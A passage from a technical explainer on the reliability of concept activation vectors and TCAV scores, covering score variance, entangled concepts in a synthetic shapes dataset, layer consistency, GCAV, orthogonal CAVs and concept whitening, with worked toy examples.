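where $V_C$ and $V_R$ are the total variances of the activations in the two groups. Suppose both are 60 and the tester has 30 clips of each kind. The CAV's variance is then 2 + 2 = 4. With 3,000 random clips it is 2 + 0.02, so almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of concept clips. Reruns with the same concept clips vary only by the 0.02, and they make the CAV look a hundred times steadier than it is.

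### Why the score may not settle

In most of the experiments in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant even as the variance of the CAV fell. This can happen because a very small rotation of the CAV can flip the sign of a sensitivity near zero, as in the zebra example earlier.

Suppose a photograph's sensitivity would be 0.02 with a perfect CAV, and the error from the random examples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. The estimated sensitivity then has the wrong sign in 42% of runs with 100 random examples, 16% with 2,500 and 2% with 10,000. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative at any $N$.

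These errors don't cancel out across photographs, because every photograph in a run shares the same CAV. Suppose 40 of 100 zebra photographs have similar gradients and sensitivities near zero, and 50 others have reliably positive sensitivities. The 40 sensitivities then change sign together between runs, and the score is either 0.5 or 0.9. Its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.001 if each of the 40 changed sign independently.

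The theory predicts a permanent plateau only when some inputs have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero. For other inputs the sign eventually settles, though this may take a much larger $N$ than the 300 in these experiments. In a later experiment with bird photographs in *α-TCAV*, the variance of the ordinary score fell as the number of examples rose from 40 to 400, though usually more slowly than $1/N$.

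### One large run or many small ones

A tester with 2,000 random images can train one CAV on all of them or split them into, say, 20 groups of 100 and average the 20 scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends a single run on all the images, using the difference of means, when the tester needs a stable direction, for instance to remove a bias from a network. It recommends many runs of modest size when the tester needs a stable score, because averaging $s$ independent scores divides the variance by $s$.

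*α-TCAV* disputes the advice about scores. Splitting a fixed number of examples among more runs makes each CAV noisier, so more of the sensitivities have the wrong sign and the average score moves towards 0.5. The paper models the sensitivity of one input as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$ for a CAV trained on $n$ examples. The chance of a positive sign is then $p = \Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and the average over $s$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/s$. The table applies these formulas to 400 examples and $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$.

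| Runs | Examples per run | Expected score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.69 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.002 |

Four runs are worse than one on both counts. A hundred runs give a very steady score, but it is close to neutral even though the concept's true effect is positive. The rule that variance falls as $1/s$ assumes adding runs doesn't make each one worse, which is true only if the tester can collect new examples for every run. Averaged scores from studies with different group sizes also aren't directly comparable, even for the same network and concept.

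### Replacing the vote with a probability

*α-TCAV* replaces each input's vote of 0 or 1 with the smooth function $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the input's sensitivity and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the function rises from 0 to 1. An input with zero sensitivity gets 0.5 for every $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the values for all inputs approach 0.5. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the values approach votes of 0 and 1, which give the ordinary TCAV score.

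A single $\alpha$ for the whole class wouldn't work well, because the CAV's error affects some gradients more than others. The paper first divides each sensitivity by its standard error $\tau_i$, which it obtains from the CAV's covariance and the input's gradient. The class score for $m$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

and the tester chooses $\kappa$. For the difference of means, the ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ is a familiar quantity. Multiply the input's gradient by the activations of each example, which leaves one number per example. The sensitivity is the difference between the two groups' averages of these numbers, so dividing it by its standard error gives an ordinary two-sample t-statistic.

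Suppose the numbers average 1.2 for 25 concept clips and 0.2 for 25 random clips, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The sensitivity is 1.0, its standard error is $\sqrt{4/25 + 4/25}$ = 0.57, and their ratio is 1.77. The ordinary vote would be 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is 0.96, which the paper interprets as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given no prior belief about its size. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average over $s$ separate runs but needs only one CAV. For $s = 5$, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the vote is 0.81.

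The paper proves that with this second setting, the score's variance is never larger than that of the average it approximates, and is about a third lower for a concept with no effect. The proof assumes that the CAVs are normally distributed with a known covariance, but in practice the tester has to estimate the covariance from the examples.

The paper tested this on photographs of birds, using a network with a fixed ResNet-18 base, ten attributes and ten species, and redrew the examples 250 times at each setting. The ordinary score varied most. The setting that imitates five runs varied least and closely followed the five-run average. The smooth scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the scores they replaced, so their benefit is that they vary less.

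The smooth score still doesn't measure the size of an effect. With 25 clips of each kind and the same spread as before, a sensitivity of 0.05 has a vote of 0.54 at $\kappa = 1$. With 25,000 of each, the vote is 0.997, because the standard error is smaller and the sign is almost certain. A tester who wants to know how much a concept matters would have to report the sensitivities themselves.

### Where students pause a lecture

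*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* uses another score, which compares each concept with a random one. Its data were 77 million clicks on the controls of 1,641 teaching videos from 66 online courses. Large pretrained models converted the transcript, slide text and frames of each 20-second segment into vectors. From these, a small network predicted whether a moment was among the top 5% of its video for pauses or for rewinds. Given one moment from the top 5% and one from the rest, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time for pauses and 76% for rewinds.

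The concepts were 15 features that research on multimedia learning links to mental effort. They included a visible formula, the instructor's face, handwriting on the slide, a change of slide, and speech that repeats the slide. GPT-5 labelled 6,000 moments for these features. On a sample of 24 moments, it agreed almost perfectly with human coders for nine of the 15 features, but agreement was no better than chance for "semantic breakpoint", where the speaker starts a new point.

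With $v_C$ for the concept's CAV, $v_R$ for the random concept's and $g$ for the gradient of a positively predicted segment, the segment counts towards the score if

$$g \cdot v_C > g \cdot v_R, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad g \cdot (v_C - v_R) > 0$$

This is an ordinary TCAV score along the difference between the two CAVs. A segment with a sensitivity of −0.1 to formulas and −0.3 to the random concept therefore counts in favour of formulas, even though a step towards formulas lowers the logit.

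The researchers repeated the procedure 25 times with different splits of the labelled data and tested the scores against 0.5, correcting for 150 comparisons. Every concept's scores differed significantly from 0.5 in at least one set of activations. Slide changes scored close to 1 in all the input vectors. Formulas mentioned in the speech raised the prediction of a pause, while formulas in the slide text lowered it.

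Many of the scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which the researchers suggest may be because the network chooses between only two classes. The network also has few layers after its input, and being close to the output can push scores to 0 or 1, as may have happened in the tennis test. An extreme score doesn't indicate an extreme effect here. Several of the scores for formulas and pausing were 0 or 1, even though moments with a formula ranked on average at the 71st percentile for pauses within their video, compared with the 67th for moments without one.

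### What counts as chance

The teaching-video study compares its scores with 0.5, as Kim and colleagues did in their paper. Comparing them with the scores of random CAVs instead, as Kim's slides suggest, matters most when the test is run only once. If random CAVs in a network score either 0 or 1, a single score of 1 for stripes means very little.

Neither comparison accounts for the concept images staying the same in every run. Suppose a tester picks 30 random photographs, calls them a concept, and compares them with 500 fresh random sets of 30. By chance, the fixed photographs will differ a little from the average photograph, and that difference affects every run. In the simplest case, the CAV is the difference of means and all images of the class share one gradient. If the fixed set lies one standard error above average along that gradient, the sensitivity is positive in 84% of runs, and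 a t-test against 0.5 gives $t$ ≈ 21. About nine in ten concepts made of random photographs would pass Kim's test with 500 runs, and about a third with ten. Replacing 0.5 with the scores of redrawn random CAVs hardly helps, because those scores also average 0.5.

A fairer baseline runs the whole procedure on sham concepts, which are fixed sets of random photographs, each as large as the real concept set. The tester would choose many such sets and average the score of each over the same number of runs as for the real concept. In the simplest case, these averages spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 32% of them are at most 0.16 or at least 0.84. When gradients differ between images, the sham scores should lie closer to 0.5, which would make a real concept easier to distinguish. Drawing the sham sets from the same source as the concept images would also show whether the real concept's score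 comes from a feature of that source, such as the padding around a cropped racket.

With the usual baselines, a tiny p-value from many reruns shows that one particular set of images affects the score consistently. A new set of images of the same concept might not. The p-value also doesn't confirm that the concept's name is right. In the teaching-video study, "semantic breakpoint" passed the test even though GPT-5's labels for it matched the human labels no better than chance. Brown and Kvinge showed in 2021 that someone can also manipulate the scores on purpose.

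More data can make a wrong direction look more convincing. In the bird photographs, some attributes are more common in some species than others, so a CAV from the pooled images partly represents the species. *α-TCAV* compared such CAVs with a reference that weights each species equally, and the two could give considerably different scores. As the number of examples grew, the pooled scores varied less from draw to draw, but their error against the balanced reference rose slightly for some of the smooth versions.

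## Red triangles: when one concept's score rises because of another

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied CAVs that mix two concepts, like those from the bird photographs. They generated images of coloured shapes so they could control how often two concepts occurred together.

### A dataset of coloured shapes

Each image in their dataset, Elements, contains four objects. In the simple version, each object is a red, green or blue square, circle, triangle or plus sign with stripes, spots or a solid fill. A class is a combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". This gives 69 classes (33 pairs and 36 triples), and an image can belong to several of them.

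A network can't recognise striped triangles by detecting stripes and triangles separately, because they may belong to different objects. Nicolson and colleagues therefore argue that an accurate network has to use the concepts that define the classes. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the data.

| Version | Objects that exist | What colour reveals about shape |
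|---|---|---|
| Independent | Every colour in every shape | Nothing |
| One-way | Red triangles, but no other red shapes; triangles can also be green or blue | A red object is always a triangle |
| Two-way | Red triangles, but no other red shapes and no other triangles | Red objects and triangles are the same objects |

### Measuring entanglement

Let $a^+$ be the activations of any image from the triangle set and $a^-$ those of any image from its negative set. The CAV for red is entangled with "triangle" if

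$$a^+ \cdot v_{\text{red}} > a^- \cdot v_{\text{red}} \quad \text{for every such pair}$$

The red classifier would also rank every triangle image above every negative one. Real activations rarely separate this cleanly, so Nicolson and colleagues looked at whole distributions. Triangle images and random images had similar values along the red CAV in the independent network, but triangle images had higher values in the other two networks.

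They also trained about 30 CAVs per concept, each with its own random images, and averaged the cosine similarities between the CAVs of different concepts. The red and triangle CAVs had no positive association in the independent network and a small one in the one-way network. In the two-way network, they were almost as similar to each other as two CAVs for the same concept.

The concept images alone can produce this pattern. An example image for red contains four red objects in whatever shapes exist in that version. In the one-way version, all four are triangles, so every example of "red" is also an example of "triangle".

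In a toy layer, the first activation is the share of red objects in the image and the second is the share of triangles. We assume that all existing colour-shape pairs are equally common and that the CAV is the difference between the two averages.

| Version | Average for red images | Average for random images | Red CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/4) | (1, 0) |
| One-way | (1, 1) | (1/9, 1/3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
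| Two-way | (1, 1) | (1/7, 1/7) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The red CAV becomes entangled with shape even though the toy layer keeps colour and shape completely separate. The effect was smaller in the real one-way network, perhaps because a trained classifier can rely mainly on colour, while a difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets.

CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and green, often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has learned that an object can't have two colours, so its red direction also means "not green" and "not blue". But the choice of negative examples could explain this too. Suppose each of $k$ equally common colours has its own activation. The average of random images is then $1/k$ in every activation, and the cosine similarity between any two colour directions is

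$$\frac{-1/k}{1 - 1/k} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, even though the network encodes each colour separately. The negative values were indeed weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, and varied roughly with the number of alternatives.

### A high score for red

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". Only the stripes and triangle concepts should score high, since colour doesn't matter to this class. Only those two did in the independent network, but red also scored high in the one-way network.

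The toy layer shows how this can happen in a network that ignores colour. Leaving stripes aside, suppose the gradient of the striped-triangle logit is (0, 1), so the logit depends on triangles and not on red. The sensitivity to the red CAV is 0 in the independent version and 0.6 in the one-way version. If every image has this gradient, red's score in the one-way version is 1.

Even slight entanglement is enough to raise the score for red. With a red CAV of about (0.995, 0.1), the sensitivity is only 0.1, but the score is still 1 because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. This would explain how red can have a high score even when the cosine similarity is small.

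Nicolson and colleagues argue that the high score is misleading because the network is unlikely to use red. They base this on its accuracy. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of these correctly. The table compares three rules it could have learned.

| An object counts as a striped triangle if it is | Result on the one-way data | Uses red? |
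|---|---|---|
| striped and triangular | No errors | No |
| striped, triangular and red | Misses green and blue striped triangles | Yes |
| striped, and either triangular or red | No errors | Yes |

Perfect accuracy excludes only the rule that requires red. The network could still treat red as a substitute for the triangular shape, because every red object in this version is a triangle. The other 2,626 test images can't show whether it does either, since they contain no red squares or circles.

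A network might well learn such a shortcut, because the concept classifiers detected colours easily in every layer of the standard network, whereas shapes and textures were harder to detect in an early layer. The one-way network still has to recognise green and blue triangles by their shape, so it may not need red, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it uses red anyway.

To decide this, the tester would take images containing a striped blue square and no triangles, change the square to red, and check whether the striped-triangle logit rises. If it does, the network uses red as evidence for the class. However, this network was never trained on red squares and may respond oddly to one. Recolouring a striped blue triangle stays within the training data, but the logit might not change even if red can substitute for the triangle shape, because the shape is already sufficient. It would therefore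 be best to run both tests on both this network and the independent one.

Better negative examples could also help. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a CAV for a confounder, a concept that happens to accompany a class, usually needs positive and negative examples from the same class. For the one-way network, this would mean comparing red triangles with green and blue ones. In the toy layer, the direction is then (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), and a network that ignores colour has a sensitivity of 0. This comparison is impossible with the two-way data, which has no triangles in other colours.

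### An artifact the network had never seen

*ICON decomposition* tests for false alarms in a setting where the right answer is clearer. It trains a network to classify skin lesions, then inserts a picture of a microscope lens into some of the test images. The network hadn't seen this artifact in training, so it couldn't have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, a type of skin cancer.

The researchers varied the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94. Importance scores from CAVs stayed high throughout. A score based on how well a linear classifier could detect the lens increased with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total importance of all 18 concepts and classes.

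They also tested a second artifact, a timestamp, on a network that had learned to rely on the lens but had never seen a timestamp. As the timestamp became more correlated with the lens in the test images, the score from ordinary CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11%.

The paper's own method gave each unseen artifact less than 1% in the last two layers. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the class, rather than testing each concept separately. When two of them could explain the same variation, the method assigns it to the one with the larger weight. This works well when one concept clearly dominates, but the choice between red and triangle in the two-way data would be arbitrary.

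A network may also respond to an artifact it never saw in training. A dark ring around a lesion, for example, might change the melanoma logit because it resembles something in the training images. Adding the lens to otherwise unchanged images and measuring the logit would directly test whether the lens affects it.

### The same concept at two layers

A concept's score can also depend on the layer. To define agreement between layers, Nicolson and colleagues use a function $f$ that turns the activations $a_1$ of an earlier layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later one. Two CAVs, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are consistent if

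$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2 \quad \text{for every input}$$

so that a step along the CAV at the earlier layer has the same effect as a step along the CAV at the later one.

They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of $v_1$. Neural networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many of their units output the larger of 0 and their input. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1 if the input starts at 2, by 0.5 if it starts at −0.5, and not at all if it starts at −3. No single step at the later layer can match all three changes.

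For a very small step and a single input, the layers can still agree. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute the same logit from the two layers, then

$$\nabla h_1 \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2 \cdot (J v_1)$$

The later CAV gives the same sensitivity if it equals $J v_1$. However, $J$ usually differs between inputs, and the later CAV comes from a separate classifier. The two CAVs can therefore give contradictory scores even if the network is consistent. They may represent different aspects of the concept. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images that matched the CAVs for "car" in an image classifier, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed recognisable parts of cars.

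They measured how often the scores conflict with

$$\text{consistency} = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

where $p$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. The measure is meant for layers whose scores are statistically significant. If all of eight layers are on the same side, the consistency is 1. If they split six to two, it is 0.5, and if they split evenly, it is 0.

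The average consistency was 0.841 for the 690 combinations of class and concept in Elements, and 0.868 for 96 combinations in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Tossing a coin for each of eight layers would give about 0.27, so the layers usually agree. But consistency was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the Elements combinations and 14% of the ImageNet ones, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

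In one case, the concept "cross" appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer of the Elements network and to count against it at the next. Since no object can be both a cross and a square, the negative result is more plausible. The concept classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate on held-out images at every layer tested, so a tester couldn't have told from their accuracy that the positive result was suspect.

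### Are smoother scores truer?

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove these conflicts with a three-step method that merges the CAVs from all layers into one global CAV.

1. For each layer, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This turns CAVs of different lengths into codes of the same length.
2. Train another network to bring together the codes for one concept from different layers and to push them away from the codes of CAVs trained on random images.
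3. Merge the aligned codes into one and use the autoencoders to turn it back into a CAV for each layer. The training minimises the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, with a penalty if the new CAVs move too far from the ones they replace.

In tests of nine pairs of concept and class in each of three image networks, the spread of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases. The table shows the results for the class "zebra" in GoogleNet.

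| Concept | Average score: separate / global CAVs | Standard deviation across layers: separate / global CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 / 0.699 | 0.185 / 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 / 0.503 | 0.232 / 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 / 0.373 | 0.218 / 0.019 |

The method was trained to reduce the spread, so the smaller spread isn't evidence that the scores are more accurate. A method that always returned 0.5 would have no spread. When He and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original CAVs, the scores did collapse to about 0.5 in every layer.

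The average scores also depend on the training settings. When He and colleagues varied the weights of the training goals, the average for stripes and zebras in GoogleNet ranged from 0.51 to 0.84, a difference large enough to lead a tester to very different conclusions.

He and colleagues say their method suppresses irrelevant concepts, such as zigzags for zebras. In GoogleNet, stripes scored well above zigzags. But in ResNet50V2, both averaged 0.597, and in MobileNetV2, zigzags scored slightly higher, at 0.628 against 0.600. They didn't test the method on a network whose use of the concepts was known. Elements would be a good first test, for example by checking whether the global CAV removes the high score for red.

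Smoothing can also hide real differences between layers. In the skin lesion experiment, *ICON decomposition* found that the network trained on images without the microscope lens still encoded the lens in early layers and filtered it out later. A score forced to be similar at every layer would describe this poorly.

The global CAV seems harder to manipulate. He et al. altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one layer resembled those of striped images. The ordinary "dotted" score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49.

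### Stripes on the left

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general.

In a convolutional network, a tester can check this with spatial norms. The CAV contains several numbers for each position in the layer's grid, and the spatial norm is the length of the vector they form. A norm close to zero means that the position contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity. An average could miss a position that matters, because positive and negative numbers cancel out. For example, the numbers (0.6, −0.6) have an average of zero but a norm of about 0.85.

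Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs trained on images with stripes on one side had higher norms on that side. When the stripes could appear anywhere, individual CAVs still had higher norms at some positions, but the norms were even across positions when averaged over many CAVs.

Another experiment used a network trained on classes that depend on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs. Position-dependent CAVs can therefore show whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears. Preliminary results from an image transformer also varied with position, but less. Spatial norms can't be used for that architecture.

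### Regular and irregular blood vessels

To see how these problems affect a realistic application, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and tested it with 15 concepts. Twelve were signs doctors look for, such as irregular blood vessels, and came with expert labels. The other three (dark corners, dark borders and rulers) were possible confounders that the researchers labelled themselves. They used 70 images per concept.

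| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the concept classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical signs | Random images | 50–65% |
| Medical signs | Images that experts had labelled "absent" for that sign | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random images | 80–90% |

With random negatives, some of the medical classifiers were no better than guessing, yet the TCAV scores looked reasonable. Irregular or atypical signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Switching to "absent" negatives made the classifiers more accurate but left the overall pattern of scores much the same. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the CAV represents its concept.

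Changing the negatives affected the CAVs themselves more clearly. With "absent" negatives, the CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. For instance, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones and zero or less with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

Nicolson and colleagues think the cause is that the opposite concepts share a negative set. A calculation supports this. Suppose two concept sets and their shared negative set are equally large random samples of the same images, so neither concept means anything. Each CAV is the difference between a concept average and the same negative average. Chance variation in the negative average then makes up half the variance of each CAV, so the expected cosine similarity between the two CAVs is about 0.5.

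The labels may also contribute, because regular and irregular vessels both require vessels to be present, and the "absent" images have none. In a toy layer, the first activation represents the presence of vessels and the second their regularity. If the average activations are (2, 1) for regular vessels, (2, −1) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for images without vessels, the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels have a cosine similarity of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. To isolate regularity, a tester could use a relative CAV that compares regular vessels with irregular ones.

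Nicolson and colleagues rejected both sets of medical scores, even though many of the scores agreed with medical knowledge. They rejected the scores from random negatives because the classifiers were inaccurate, and the scores from "absent" negatives because the CAVs were suspiciously similar.

The CAVs for the confounders were better. Their spatial norms were often highest in the expected places, such as the corners for dark corners. But for dark borders, the norms were high only at the top, so the researchers randomly flipped the example images and retrained the CAVs. This raised the classifiers' accuracy and made the TCAV scores significant in more layers, although the norms barely changed.

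Even so, the scores didn't establish whether the network relied on the confounders. There was weak evidence that it was sensitive to dark corners. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma logit at one layer and lower it at another, and the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### What to check before trusting a score

Nicolson and colleagues still consider CAVs useful, but recommend training them at several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected cosine similarities, and plotting spatial norms. They reviewed studies that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision and found that almost none had taken any of these steps. The few exceptions had tested several layers but had not taken the other two steps.

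The similarity check is better at detecting entanglement than at ruling it out. In the one-way network, red scored high even though its CAV was only slightly similar to the one for triangle, so there is no obvious threshold below which entanglement can be ruled out. The check also can't show which of two entangled concepts the network uses. Determining that requires images in which the concepts occur separately, or a method that forces their CAVs apart.

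## Beards and neckties: separating correlated concept directions

In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties appear almost only on men, so the CAVs for these two concepts point in similar directions. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues train such CAVs together and penalise any overlap between them, without changing the network. Concept whitening, an older method, changes the network so that named concepts lie along separate axes.

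### Two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6

Suppose a toy layer has one activation for beards and one for neckties, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Half of the people in the photographs have a beard. Two thirds of the bearded people wear a necktie, compared with one third of the others. The average activations are then (1, 2/3) for people with a beard and (0, 1/3) for people without one, and the difference is (1, 1/3). The beard CAV therefore points along (3, 1), and by the same calculation the necktie CAV points along (1, 3). Both vectors have length √10, so their cosine similarity is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6.

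Scaled to unit length, the CAVs are about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). A unit step along the necktie CAV raises the projection onto the beard CAV by about 0.6. If the CAVs were perpendicular, the same step would not change that projection.

The simplest way to make the two CAVs perpendicular is to keep one fixed and subtract from the other its projection onto the fixed one. If the beard CAV $b$ and the necktie CAV $n$ are unit vectors and $b$ stays fixed, the new necktie direction is $n - (n \cdot b)\,b$, scaled back to length 1. The result depends on which CAV stays fixed. The last column of the table gives the beard sensitivity of a class logit that depends only on neckties and has gradient (0, 1).

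| Method | Beard CAV | Necktie CAV | Sensitivity to beards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.32 |
| Subtraction, beard fixed | (0.95, 0.32) | (−0.32, 0.95) | 0.32 |
| Subtraction, necktie fixed | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | −0.32 |
| Both CAVs turn equally | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Subtraction attributes the whole overlap to one of the two concepts, and here it gives a wrong answer whichever concept is chosen. Rotating both CAVs by the same angle recovers the directions the layer uses.

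### A penalty for overlap

Erogullari and colleagues start from PatternCAVs, which are differences of means, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how badly the CAVs fit the activations of their concepts. Each row of $C$ is a unit-length CAV, so $CC^\top$ holds their pairwise cosine similarities. The penalty subtracts the identity matrix $I$, which sets the diagonal to zero, and sums the squares of the entries. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 appears twice in the matrix and contributes 2 × 0.36 = 0.72.

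With $\alpha = 0$, each concept gets its ordinary PatternCAV. If $\alpha$ is very large, any set of perpendicular directions is acceptable, including random ones that detect nothing.

In between, the fit determines how far each CAV turns. Turning a rare concept's CAV worsens the fit less, because fewer examples constrain it. This helps because a rare concept's CAV usually contains more of the common concept than the common concept's CAV contains of the rare one. Suppose 50 of 100 people have beards and ten wear neckties, eight of them bearded. The beard CAV is then (1, 0.12) and the necktie CAV (0.33, 1) before scaling. The best-fitting perpendicular pair is again (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the necktie CAV has to turn much further. This works because the toy layer keeps the two concepts separate.

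To track progress, Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of concept $i$ among $n$ concepts as

$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(c_i, c_j)|$$

The score is 0.4 for each CAV in the toy pair and 1 for a CAV that is perpendicular to all the others. Averaging the scores over all concepts can hide a pair with a high cosine. If beard and necktie had a cosine of 0.6 and all other pairs among 40 concepts were perpendicular, beard and necktie would each score 0.985 and the average would be 0.999. Testers should also check the individual cosines.

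The tester can also choose which pairs to separate most strongly. The loss multiplies the entries for those pairs by a weight $\beta$ before squaring them. With $\beta = 100$, a chosen pair counts 10,000 times as much as an unweighted pair with the same overlap. A weight below 1 reduces the penalty for pairs that should be allowed to overlap.

### Forty attributes and a biased set of birds

The main experiments use CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes, and FunnyBirds, a set of generated birds. In FunnyBirds, Erogullari and colleagues paired each beak type with one tail type in 70% of cases and with each of the two remaining tail types in 15%. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on both datasets and computed CAVs at the last convolutional layer.

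They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept projects further along the CAV than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They plotted the results as curves without listing exact values. In all four combinations of network and dataset, average orthogonality reached or came close to 1 within 300 passes over the data. In most combinations, the AUROC rose a little at first and then settled slightly below its peak.

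They also tried values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$ for VGG16 on CelebA. Between $10^{-4}$ and 1, the CAVs became fully perpendicular and detected their concepts slightly better on average than without the penalty. At larger values, the AUROC fell sharply.

Among individual concepts, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" hardly changed. "Young" may have lost AUROC because people judge age partly by grey hair and a double chin, which are also on the list. A CAV for "young" that has to be perpendicular to the CAVs for both can make less use of these features.

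A stable AUROC is also limited evidence, because a beard CAV can score well partly by detecting neckties if the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs. A stricter test would have compared each CAV with the true change in activations, as Pahde and colleagues did with their own generated birds. FunnyBirds would allow this comparison, but Erogullari and colleagues report only orthogonality and AUROC for its birds.

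### A necktie without a moustache

The practical benefits are clearer when the CAVs are used to edit images. Erogullari and colleagues took an image generator that encodes a face as a vector and rebuilds the picture from it. They trained CAVs on these vectors, then added the necktie CAV to them in different amounts. The ordinary CAV gave people neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The orthogonal CAV added neckties with much less of these other features. The evidence consists of example pictures, so it doesn't establish how often the method works.

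In another experiment, they planted a shortcut and then tried to remove it. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of people with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The network's accuracy was poor when every test photograph had a timestamp, which confirmed that it relied on the shortcut.

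They then removed the timestamp's direction from the activations while the network was running.

| CAV removed | All test photographs have timestamps | No timestamps or boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Slightly better than the uncorrected network | Much worse than the uncorrected network |
| Orthogonal | Performs well | Performs well |

Blond hair is a likely cause of the damage on clean photographs. Confusing the timestamp with the box can't be the cause, since neither is present. If 15% of the people are blond, about 93% of the photographs with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 10% of the rest. The difference of means then contains a large blond-hair component, and removing it takes away evidence the network needs. "Blond hair" is one of the 40 attributes, so the penalty pushes the timestamp's CAV away from it.

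This is good evidence that orthogonal CAVs can be better for editing a network. But Erogullari and colleagues don't report TCAV scores, so it's unclear whether their CAVs would also remove false alarms such as the high score for red in the striped-triangle test.

### Changing the network instead

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, argue that a network has no reason to keep concepts apart unless training makes it do so. They replace one of its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, with a module that computes

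$$\hat z = Q^\top W (z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector, $\mu$ its average and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Multiplying by $W$ "whitens" the activations, making them uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. The matrix $Q$ then rotates them so that example images of concept $j$ have the highest possible average value along axis $j$. Training alternates between improving the classifier and, every 20 batches, improving the rotation. An already trained network needs only one more pass over the data.

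The change has little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested four networks on Places365, a dataset of scenes, using cropped pictures of objects as concepts. Accuracy shifted by −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points.

To measure separation, they divided the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet18 and 0.35 with whitening. Training the ordinary network to classify the concepts as well lowered it only to 0.85, so a network can learn to classify concepts without separating them much. These similarities are computed between whole activation vectors, so anything that all images share raises them. A CAV subtracts one average from another, which cancels the shared part, so 0.94 doesn't mean that ordinary CAVs would overlap that much.

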